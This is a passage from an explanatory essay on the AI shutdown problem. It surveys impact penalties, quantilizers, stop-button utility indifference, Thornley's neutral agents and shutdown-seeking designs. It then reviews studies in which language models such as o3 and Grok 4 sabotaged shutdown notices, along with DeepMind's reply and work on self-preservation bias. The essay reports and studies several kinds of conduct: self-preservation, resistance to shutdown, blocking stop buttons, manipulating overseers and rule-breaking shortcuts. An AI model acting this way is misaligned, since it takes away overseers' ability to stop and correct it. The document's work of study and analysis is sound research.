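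An impact penalty also gives the machine a reason to make its measured impact as low as it can. An Arbital article warns that the machine may search through strange plans for one that lowers the measurement in the twentieth decimal place, and so find any subtle flaw in the measure. The article therefore recommends combining the penalty with some form of mild optimisation.

Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a penalty that applies more directly to instrumental incentives. Attainable utility preservation compares how well the agent could pursue each of a set of other goals, which may be random, after taking an action and after doing nothing. The agent loses points for any difference, whether its abilities have grown or shrunk. Suppose the broom could earn 5 points on average from the other goals if it did nothing, 5.1 after filling the cauldron, and 40 after seizing the waterworks. With a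 penalty of 0.01 per point of difference, filling the cauldron scores 0.989 and seizing the waterworks scores about 0.65. The resources that made the waterworks attractive now lower the score for seizing it, even though the penalty doesn't mention waterworks.

Blocking a shutdown would also incur a large penalty. If the owner is about to switch the machine off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so stopping her would greatly change its abilities.

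Turner and colleagues first tested the method in small grid worlds. In 2020 they tried it in SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent can easily wreck patterns unrelated to its task. With only one randomly generated extra goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, at a modest loss of performance. This is encouraging, but agents in SafeLife don't look for loopholes as a more capable planner might. The penalty measures only the agent's own abilities, so such a planner could build a helper and leave those abilities nearly unchanged. The penalty also discourages the agent from gaining abilities for good reasons, and the strawberry task would require many new ones.

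### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to maximising. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it is a formal version of satisficing that doesn't treat all sufficiently good plans alike. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability. This could be the probability that a person would follow the plan.
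2. Rank the plans by expected score.
3. Keep the highest-ranked plans until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, counting only part of the last plan if necessary.
4. Pick one of these plans at random, in proportion to the base probability it has left.

The fourth step multiplies the probability of each plan it keeps by 1/q, so that the total is 1 again. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If D(a) is the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then

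Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

If a harmful plan has a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 follows it with a probability of at most one in ten thousand, however high the plan scores. Suppose Mickey's broom is such a quantilizer, and its base distribution describes what apprentices do when he asks them to fill the cauldron.

| Plan | Chance of a full cauldron | Base probability | Probability with q = 0.01 |
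|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it carelessly | 0.80 | 30% | 0 |
| Fill it properly | 0.95 | 60% | 0 |
| Fill it and check | 0.99 | 9.9999% | 99.99% |
| Divert the river | 0.9999 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Copying the apprentices scores 0.909 on average. The quantilizer scores 0.990 and diverts the river one time in ten thousand. A maximiser scores 0.9999, about 0.01 more than the quantilizer, but diverts the river every time.

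The bound on probabilities also limits expected harm. If apprentices cause an average of $2 of damage per cauldron, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $20 on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most $200. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to put in the objective, provided the base distribution rarely produces them. Taylor proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score while guaranteeing the same limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. Searching the heap for the best apple by a flawed standard might instead pick out the rotten one.

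A quantilizer can also avoid the satisficer's tendency to approve a maximiser as its replacement. If people would rarely respond to an empty cauldron by building a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

### What the bound leaves open

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. If one apprentice in 200 floods the workshop, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could flood it half the time and stay within the bound. The power-seeking results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also apply to quantilizers. Weaker optimization does little good if power-gathering plans are already common in the base distribution.

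Repetition weakens the guarantee too. If a broom has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of diverting the river each time it fills a cauldron, it has a 63% chance of diverting the river at least once while filling 10,000 cauldrons. The problem is worse if the machine quantilizes each step of a plan instead of the whole plan. With q = 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely, so a six-step sequence can become a million times as likely. A harmful sequence that people would follow one time in a million could then become nearly certain. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

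The same formula also limits how useful a quantilizer can be. It can't make a brilliant plan much more likely than an equally rare terrible one. If one human plan in a billion would produce two identical strawberries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. Making q small enough to find it reliably would also remove the protection against equally rare harmful plans. Quantilizers therefore suit jobs that people already do fairly well, such as filling cauldrons, much better than jobs nobody has ever done.

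*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) is the most direct test. It first works out when the guarantee applies. The designer states part of what she wants as a reward and shows the rest through demonstrations. If the unstated part can only make an action worse, or can make it better only up to a limit, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result. If unstated benefits can be arbitrarily large, the guarantee fails because a very good action in the demonstrations can offset a terrible one in the average, and plain imitation is then the safest choice.

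Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and reinforcement learning agents in three simulated games, each with a flawed reward. One game rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the reinforcement learning agent parked it on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the agent leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

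The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents by the designer's real standard in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat simple imitation with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one of the three in which the guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games, 380 for pinball, and only approximated the behaviour that the theorem describes.

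These results support the claim that quantilizing reduces the damage from a badly chosen reward. They are weaker evidence that quantilizing is worth the extra effort over copying the demonstrations. None of the games gave the agent an opportunity to acquire extra resources. One crude way to build a quantilizer is to draw 100 plans from the base distribution and follow the best. A one-in-a-million plan then has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being drawn, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Training a system to behave like a quantilizer is harder, and a commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls how to do it an open problem.

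## A task that comes with a stop button

An owner could tell the robot, "Fetch the coffee, but stop if I press the red button." This instruction makes the off switch part of the task, unlike limits on effort and side effects. The robot then scores points for stopping as well as for fetching coffee, and its incentives depend on how many points it gets for each.

### Too few points or too many

Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 and the robot spills one coffee in ten, so an uninterrupted errand is worth 0.9. The owner presses the button with probability 0.2, and the robot then scores s for stopping. If it leaves the button alone, it expects

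0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2s = 0.72 + 0.2s.

The robot could first block the button. This prevents a press, but the coffee cools while the robot does it, so the errand is worth only 0.85. The robot could instead pester its owner, which also lowers the errand's value to 0.85 but raises the chance of a press to 0.6. Pestering therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6s.

| Points for stopping, s | Leave the button alone | Block it | Pester the owner | Best plan |
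|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.34 | block |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | leave alone |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 1.54 | pester |

The robot has a reason to block the button if s is below 0.65, and a reason to provoke a press if s is above 0.95. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove in *Corrigibility* that, whatever an agent gives up by interfering with its button, a low enough score for stopping makes it worthwhile to prevent a press, and a high enough score makes it worthwhile to cause one. The second case can also be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do damage on purpose so that its programmers press it.

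The safe range between the two narrows as interference takes less value from the errand. If blocking or pestering lowered that value by only 0.001, s would have to lie between about 0.895 and 0.901. The range also moves during the errand. Suppose the designer has set s at 0.8, and the robot discovers that the coffee machine is faulty, so the errand is now worth only 0.3. Leaving the button alone then scores 0.40 and pestering the owner scores 0.58. Good news has the opposite effect. In an example from *Corrigibility*, an agent that wins the lottery has much more to lose from a press.

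### What a well-behaved agent would do

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. At a minimum, they require the system to tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off, not to manipulate or deceive its programmers, to tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

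For the stop button, they turn these into five conditions on the score:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. In all other respects, the agent pursues its ordinary task.

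Soares and colleagues don't think penalties for interference can meet these conditions, because the agent could look for a kind of interference they don't cover, as the coffee robot does when it locks the door. They say that if a toaster design burns the bread, the next step isn't to add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil.

### Compensation for an undelivered coffee

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, begins with a person who holds a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. This doesn't prevent misbehaviour, because the AI can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it gains nothing by taking control of them.

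*Corrigibility* works out a version for the stop button. Let N be the score for the ordinary task and S the score for behaviour after a press. For the coffee robot, S could be 0 for stopping and −1 for carrying on. The robot scores N if nobody presses the button, and S + f if somebody does, where

f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses).

The designer's formula recalculates f for each action the robot could take before the press. If the robot leaves the button alone, f is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, so it expects 0.9 with or without a press. If it pesters its owner, it expects 0.85 in both cases, and blocking the button also leaves it with 0.85. Leaving the button alone is therefore the robot's best choice, however likely a press is. If the coffee machine is faulty, the compensation falls to 0.3 along with the value of the errand. Once the owner presses the button, the robot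 stops, because f no longer depends on anything it does and stopping scores 1 more than carrying on.

Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any of its ordinary score to change the chance that someone presses the button. Before a press, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues the ordinary task and believes nobody will press the button. This satisfies conditions 1 and 5 and removes the simple incentives to block a press or pester people into one.

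### The helper and the little arm

An agent that behaves as if nobody will press the stop button has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the coffee robot builds a helper to grind the beans. The errand is worth 0.92 if the helper has no link to the button, and 0.919 if it has one, because fitting the link takes a moment. To encourage the robot to fit it, the designer makes S subtract 100 points if the helper keeps running after a press. But f rises to 0.92 + 100 to compensate, so the robot still expects 0.92 without the link, whether or not the button is pressed, and leaves the link out.

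The original example in *Corrigibility* is an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't spend any effort on making the machines stop. *Human Control* (2023) includes this concern in its definition of shutdown, which counts a system as shut down only if its subagents are too. Soares and colleagues think the compensation formula is hard to repair here because conditions 4 and 5 conflict. An agent that only pursues its task until the button is pressed can't also spend time on staying stoppable. Telling it to put staying stoppable above everything else would be no better, since it could then spend enormous resources on checking its button repeatedly, like the machine that recounts its paperclips.

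Indifference also gives the robot an incentive to make sure that failed errands end in a press, because the compensation depends on how well the errand goes, on average, when nobody presses the button. Suppose the robot builds an arm that presses the button whenever it spills the coffee. Every errand without a press is now a success, so the expected score rises from 0.9 to 1, although the owner gets no more coffee than before. *Corrigibility* describes an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An arm that presses the button after tails raises its expected score from 5 to 10. An agent that can't build an arm could instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button for it.

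Soares and colleagues think this might be fixed by basing the compensation on what would have happened without a press, instead of averaging over the cases in which no press occurred. They left that to later work and concluded that nobody yet had a score that met all five conditions.

### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published more general results, which concern an agent's preferences and don't depend on any particular formula for the score. His agent can leave its button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out the six premises of his first theorem:

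1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
2. Its preferences are transitive. If it prefers tea to water and coffee to tea, it prefers coffee to water.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
4. Shifting probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. It plans by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards.
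6. It is indifferent to tampering with the button as such. Only the results of tampering matter to it.

An agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button isn't pressed will therefore reliably try to prevent the press, while one that prefers the outcome it expects after a press will try to cause it.

An agent might still rank running and stopping equally and leave the button alone. A further theorem shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are complete. Roughly, completeness means that when the agent has no preference between two outcomes, improving either one creates a preference. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) compares this to a knife edge. A coffee robot that ranked running and stopping equally would prefer running if the beans were slightly better. *The Veto Variable* quotes another of Thornley's results, that patient agents will often interfere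 with the button even when they must give something up to do so, and that the more patient they are, the more they will give up.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* challenges the sixth premise with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but he drops it when his owner tells him to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes might prefer to keep running, yet also prefer obeying a request to stop over resisting it. The agent would then not be indifferent to tampering after a request. The request could also change the agent's beliefs about whether continuing is a good idea, as in the off-switch game.

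Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train an aversion to tampering. The paper argues in response that they need to do so only if the agent would otherwise ignore urgent requests. Both points have some merit, but they concern agents with more complex goals than the robot in Russell's example. If the robot's only objective is to deliver coffee, the sixth premise is true by construction, whatever the owner says to the robot.

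### Preferences between runs of the same length

Thornley himself proposes giving up complete preferences. He would train agents to have preferences only between "trajectories", or possible lives of the agent, that have the same length. If shutdown comes at noon either way, such an agent prefers making three coffees to making two. But it has no preference between any life that ends at noon and any that ends at one o'clock, even if the longer life contains a thousand more coffees.

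No single numerical score can represent these preferences, but they aren't incoherent. Thornley mentions somebody who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

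This definition suggests that the agent would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that a competent agent can't be certain when somebody will shut it down, so it always chooses between gambles in which every lifespan has some chance, rather than between definite lifespans. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow a shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

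| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

A maximiser would resist shutdown, since it has an incentive of 0.6 paperclips to do so. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether it runs for one step or two, so it always allows shutdown. It gives no weight to the extra probability of a longer run. Thornley compares the agent to a customer who likes every flavour on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally well, and so won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel. He calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between runs of different lengths.

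The proof covers only resistance that makes the agent lose something it values. If the agent could cut the wire to its button without losing even a fraction of a paperclip, cutting the wire and leaving it alone would be tied in both columns, and neutrality wouldn't determine which the agent does.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion: whether or not you go to jail, you would rather not have paid, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. He replies that the reasoning fails there because you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than not pay and have a smashed one, whereas his agent has no such preference between a longer life and a shorter one.

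This defends the agent against an accusation of irrationality, but its owner may well have the preference that the agent lacks. Suppose a robot makes one coffee an hour, and could spend an hour charging to run for ten hours instead of two. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, then for any given time until shutdown, the robot makes one fewer coffee if it charges, so it has no reason to plug itself in.

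### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested part of this proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* by training simple agents to collect coins in grid worlds. An agent could choose a longer run by stepping on a button that delayed its shutdown. It played the same world repeatedly, and each coin gave less reward the more often the agent had already chosen a run of that length. The agent couldn't see or remember its earlier choices, so it couldn't alternate between lengths and had to choose at random to score well. The agents learned to do this while still collecting coins effectively for whichever length they chose.

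Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the experiment with neural networks and tested them in grid worlds they had not seen in training. On a neutrality scale where 1 means an even split between two lengths, agents trained with two standard methods, PPO and A2C, scored 0.75 and 0.77. Both collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, which was 11% and 18% better than agents with an ordinary reward. The improvement surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choice keeps the agents from fitting their training worlds too closely.

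The measure of usefulness is generous. In one of the grid worlds, the short run offers a coin worth 2 and the long run a coin worth 4. An agent that delays shutdown half the time gets the maximum usefulness score but collects only 3 on average, while one that always delays collects 4. If the long run's coin were worth 400, the first agent would average 201 and the second 400. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that such losses have no upper limit, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary sense of usefulness.

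They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. Before training, the average probability of choosing a long run was 99.5% for Qwen and 78.9% for Llama. After training, both models chose long runs close to 50% of the time on new problems and almost never chose the bad runs.

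The more important test used 500 problems of a kind the models had not trained on. Like Thornley's paperclip agent, the model could raise its expected score by making a later shutdown more likely, but this lowered its score for each particular length. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports these results:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing the shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
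| Problems where influencing it was the most likely choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

A fully neutral agent would score zero in both rows. How close the models came depends on how they choose among their options. The trained Qwen would almost never interfere if it always took its most likely option. If it instead picked options at random according to its own probabilities, it would interfere about 30% of the time. At that rate, the chance of interfering at least once in ten independent choices is about 97%.

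The trained Llama was also reluctant to influence its shutdown when doing so gave it a better score for every length, even though neutrality would favour influencing it in that case. It may have learned something closer to "leave the shutdown alone" than to Thornley's rule. That might suit its owner, but it makes the result weaker evidence for the theory. All of these were also choices between labelled options in a text, with no real shutdown involved.

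A comment on *Towards shutdownable agents*, replying to a question about subagents, acknowledges that the proposal doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent's helpers will obey the stop button. A neutral agent would build helpers if this looked like a good move for each possible length of time before shutdown, whether or not the helpers obeyed the button. The comment adds that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice.

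### Robots that seek their own shutdown

Conitzer's suggestion of making shutdown an AI's main goal is similar to a proposal by two philosophers. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down and having it do useful work as a means to that. For example, the owner of a coffee robot would tell it that she will switch it off once she has her coffee. One advantage they claim is that the goal works as a tripwire. If the robot becomes capable enough to escape her control and reach the switch, it turns itself off and harms nobody. The owner doesn't get her coffee, but she learns that the robot is more capable than she thought.

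The difficulty is the one Soares and colleagues found with a large reward for stopping. Suppose the owner keeps her promise 95% of the time and the errand takes 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a value of 1 for shutdown, fetching the coffee is worth 0.95 × 0.99^20, or about 0.78. Throwing cups at customers gets the robot switched off after one step with probability 0.99, which is worth about 0.98. Throwing cups is worth about 0.20 more than fetching the coffee, so the robot has an incentive to do it.

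The owner could remove this incentive by refusing to switch off a robot that misbehaves, but then she couldn't use the switch in an emergency. She could also put the switch within the robot's reach, but it would press it at once and never fetch anything. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent, designed by Martin and colleagues in 2016, that shuts down immediately if it can. Goldstein and Robinson consider the manipulation problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do. They may be right about a robot that can do little damage, but the coffee example suggests that the proposal depends on good behaviour being the quickest or surest way to be switched off.

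### Override as a cost to every goal

*The Veto Variable* (2026) approaches the stop button from the other side and asks what a human power to override a machine costs the machine's goal. Let X be the score the machine expects if nobody ever intervenes, v the chance that somebody does, and L the average loss when they do. The machine then expects

X − vL.

If a coffee is worth 1 and there is a 10% chance of an override that loses the whole coffee, the expected value of the task is 0.9. The same subtraction applies to proving a theorem or making paperclips, so lowering the chance of an override raises the expected value for all of these goals.

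The paper acknowledges that this is nearly true by definition once its conditions hold, and those conditions exclude many cases. The machine must expect no benefit from overrides, either as information about what people want or as a way to catch its mistakes. If the owner's interventions also prevented spills worth 0.15 of a coffee, the robot would gain 0.05 from her having the button. The paper also exempts Thornley's agents, because their preferences are incomplete. By the same reasoning, the compensated robot has an L of zero, and a robot that seeks shutdown has a negative L. Overrides therefore set back every goal only among machines whose objectives treat an override as a loss, which these designs try to avoid.

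The paper's more original argument is that even a machine with a benevolent goal can have an incentive to manipulate the people who can override it. The paper gives no worked numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a machine's objective is the total welfare of a million people, at one point each, and 100 officials can override it. It predicts that their overrides would lower the total by 1%, or 10,000 points. Killing everybody would score zero, so the goal rules that out. But manipulating the officials so that they never intervene would lower the total by at most 100 points, even if it ruined their lives completely. The machine would therefore gain at least 9,900 points overall.

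This result depends partly on whose welfare suffers. Manipulation would no longer be worthwhile if living under a machine that nobody can overrule made every person worse off by 0.01 points or more. The result would also fail if the objective forbade the machine to violate people's autonomy for any number of points. The strongest exception, according to the paper, is that a machine would have a reason to leave the officials free to act if it expected them to catch mistakes worth more than 10,000 points.

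The incentive also shrinks if the officials rarely have reason to intervene. If overrides reduce the total by only 0.01%, the machine could gain at most 100 points by preventing them, no more than the officials might lose from being manipulated. A failed attempt could also provoke the override it was meant to prevent.

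## Language models solving maths problems under a shutdown notice

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, put language models in much the same position as Russell's coffee robot. Each model had a small job to finish and, partway through, received a notice that its machine was about to shut down. Some models prevented the shutdown and finished the job. Few people dispute this result, but researchers disagree about why the models did it and what it implies for other tasks.

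### The maths test

In Palisade's experiment, a model works through a short series of simple maths problems on a simulated computer, typing a command to get each new problem. After a few problems, the model sees a notice that the next such command will shut down the machine. If it carries on as instructed, it loses its chance to finish. Palisade counts a run as shutdown resistance if the model prevents the shutdown, whatever the reason.

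The incentive is stronger here than on most coffee errands, because the coffee robot faced only some chance p of being shut down on the way, and under the notice p is 1. Suppose finishing the problems is worth 1 point and nothing else counts. Typing the command then scores 0, while trying to prevent the shutdown has an expected score equal to its chance of working, so a maximiser would try even if that chance were 1 in 100.

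An instruction to allow the shutdown changes this, because the maths is then no longer all that counts. In an early round, Palisade ran each model 100 times with such an instruction. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that three OpenAI models prevented the shutdown: codex-mini in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed it every time.

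Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade then tested thirteen models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), with 1,000 runs per condition. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not instructed to allow it. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

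To make the instruction clearer, Palisade added that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its current task. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. A stronger version, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, ends with "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." It reduced Grok 4's resistance rate to 2%.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. In that condition, o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of runs. One might expect the instruction to work better there, because the system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions, which a model receives before the user's first message and which usually take priority.

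### Two instructions that conflict

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed a more mundane explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The user had asked the model to finish the maths and also to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. Nobody had specified which request took priority, and the model sometimes prioritised the maths.

They built a similar test, mainly for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and changed the instructions step by step. The table shows how often each model complied, out of 1,000 runs for Gemini and 500 for each OpenAI model.

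| Set-up | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% | not reported |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% | not reported |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% | 100% |

The first two figures aren't comparable with Palisade's because DeepMind counted any step other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply. A model that tried to submit its answers early or save its work failed by this standard, even if it then let the shutdown happen.

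Gemini's written reasoning supported the explanation. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the second set-up, its reasoning mentioned a need to complete its main task, or at least not to lose its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also showed uncertainty about whether the shutdown notice was real or part of the challenge Gemini was meant to solve.

The third set-up changed the order of priority and also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

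A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated both tests on o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model prevented the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, somewhat less often than Palisade found. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it never did in another 100 runs. This is a useful independent check, but behaviour that occurs 1% of the time could easily not appear in 100 runs.

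### Does ambiguity rule out an instrumental reason?

DeepMind's explanation is compatible with an instrumental one. Suppose the model scores 1 point for following whichever instruction matters more to the user, and believes there is a probability a that this is the instruction to allow shutdown. Its expected score is a if it allows the shutdown and 1 − a if it prevents it. If a is 0.2, the model has an incentive of 0.6 to prevent the shutdown. If a clearer prompt raises a to 0.99, the same calculation gives an incentive of −0.98, so the model complies.

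A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made a similar objection. On this view, the model infers that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but gives higher priority to explicit instructions against it. People can suppress each unwanted behaviour with another instruction, but only if they have thought of that behaviour first.

One of the researchers answered by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists because this particular shutdown would stop it from doing its current task. In the general kind, training has made it tend to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought instruction following and the narrow kind were enough to explain the results, and that the test therefore provided little evidence of the general kind. The commenter replied that the narrow reasoning worried him because a model could repeat it in one task after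 another.

The coffee argument only requires that a system resist shutdown to finish its task, since Russell's robot has no wish to survive. The maths test with clear priorities shows that the incentive to resist can disappear when the objective includes permission to stop, but it doesn't show that a model would comply if its objective left that permission out.

### Palisade's reply

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that Palisade had claimed AI chatbots might be developing a "survival drive". Palisade has since denied claiming that the models resisted shutdown out of an overall wish to survive. It agrees with Nanda that much of the behaviour comes from a drive to complete tasks.

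Palisade disputes how much a clearer instruction helps. It found that not every model stopped resisting when instructed to give shutdown priority. DeepMind tried Palisade's instructions in its own test and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's. The two groups' findings are compatible because DeepMind reported no results for Grok 4, the model that resisted most often after Palisade's instructions.

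*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the problem lies largely with that one model. This is true when the instruction is in the user's message, but when the instruction was in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in nearly a quarter of runs. The paper's stronger cautions are that Palisade studied only one kind of task and that the models' resistance did no significant harm.

Palisade also argues that researchers can find prompts that remove almost any behaviour and, with enough searching, can probably find prompts that produce almost any behaviour. It therefore matters how hard they searched. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance in roughly the second thing it tried, which suggests the behaviour was not especially rare in tests of this kind. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that when researchers deliberately look for troubling behaviour, it remains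 unclear how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### Calculation, habit or imitation

There are at least three reasons why a model might prevent the shutdown. It might calculate that it can't finish the maths otherwise. It might have a habit of finishing, because training rewarded completed tasks and seldom rewarded stopping. Or it might imitate stories about AI systems that fight for their lives, which are common in the text that language models learn from. All three predict resistance in the original test, but they make different predictions when the test changes:

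| Change to the test | If the model calculates | If it has a habit of finishing | If it imitates stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the last answer | allows it | allows it | may still resist |
| The remaining answers no longer count | allows it | still resists | may still resist |
| Resistance rarely works and loses points already earned | resists less | little change | little change |
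| The notice sounds less like a threat to the model's life, with the same effect on the task | no change | no change | resists less |

DeepMind ran the first of these tests. All three models complied every time, which is evidence against both imitation and a general survival drive. The result doesn't help distinguish calculation from habit, because under either explanation the model had nothing left to do and so no reason to resist.

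The second change would separate them best, because a habit should persist even when finishing is pointless. Neither Palisade's main results nor DeepMind's include this test, but experiments with other tasks come close. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style jobs, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. Agents took a shortcut in 5.1% of the 1,680 runs. In one job, an agent had to submit its analyses before its machine went out of service, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown.

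When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the job and in under 1% if it didn't. When the rules forbade it, they took it in 4 of 210 runs if the approved procedure worked and in 37 of 210 if the researchers had blocked that procedure. Both comparisons suggest that agents took the shortcut partly because it was useful, since a simple habit of taking shortcuts would not explain why they rarely took it when it didn't help.

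But telling an agent that success was critical did not change how often it broke rules. If an agent weighs the job against a fixed aversion to breaking rules, making the job more valuable should make it break them more often. The rate was already so low, though, that 210 runs might not reveal a small effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that instrumental incentives are part of the cause, but they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user's interests.

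Researchers could run the third test by changing the odds, as in the coffee formula. If the notice gave a 30% chance of shutdown, and a failed attempt to prevent it lost the model all its points, a calculating model would make the attempt when it had a 10% chance of failing but not when it had a 50% chance. A model acting from habit would have no particular reason to behave differently in the two cases.

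The evidence on threatening language is mixed. DeepMind's models complied even when told that a newer model would replace them. But they already had a clear instruction to put shutdown first, which may have left no resistance for the threat to increase. TRT World reports that in Palisade's tests, models resisted more often when told that they would "never run again". This could be imitation or calculation. A model that is restarted later may still be able to finish the maths, but one that is shut down permanently can't. A clean test would change only the wording and keep the model's chance of finishing later the same.

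### Evidence from models without an unfinished job

If a model resists shutdown or replacement when it has no task to finish, finishing a task can't be its reason. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model answered twice with the same figures, once as the system already in use and once as its proposed replacement. If it chose to keep the old system when cast as that system, but to install the new one when cast as the replacement, its answer depended on its role rather than the figures.

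Most models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation bias, but a lawyer who argues for whichever client hires her would score 100% on this test. The models may have been playing the roles in the prompt, which would be closer to imitation than to a wish to survive.

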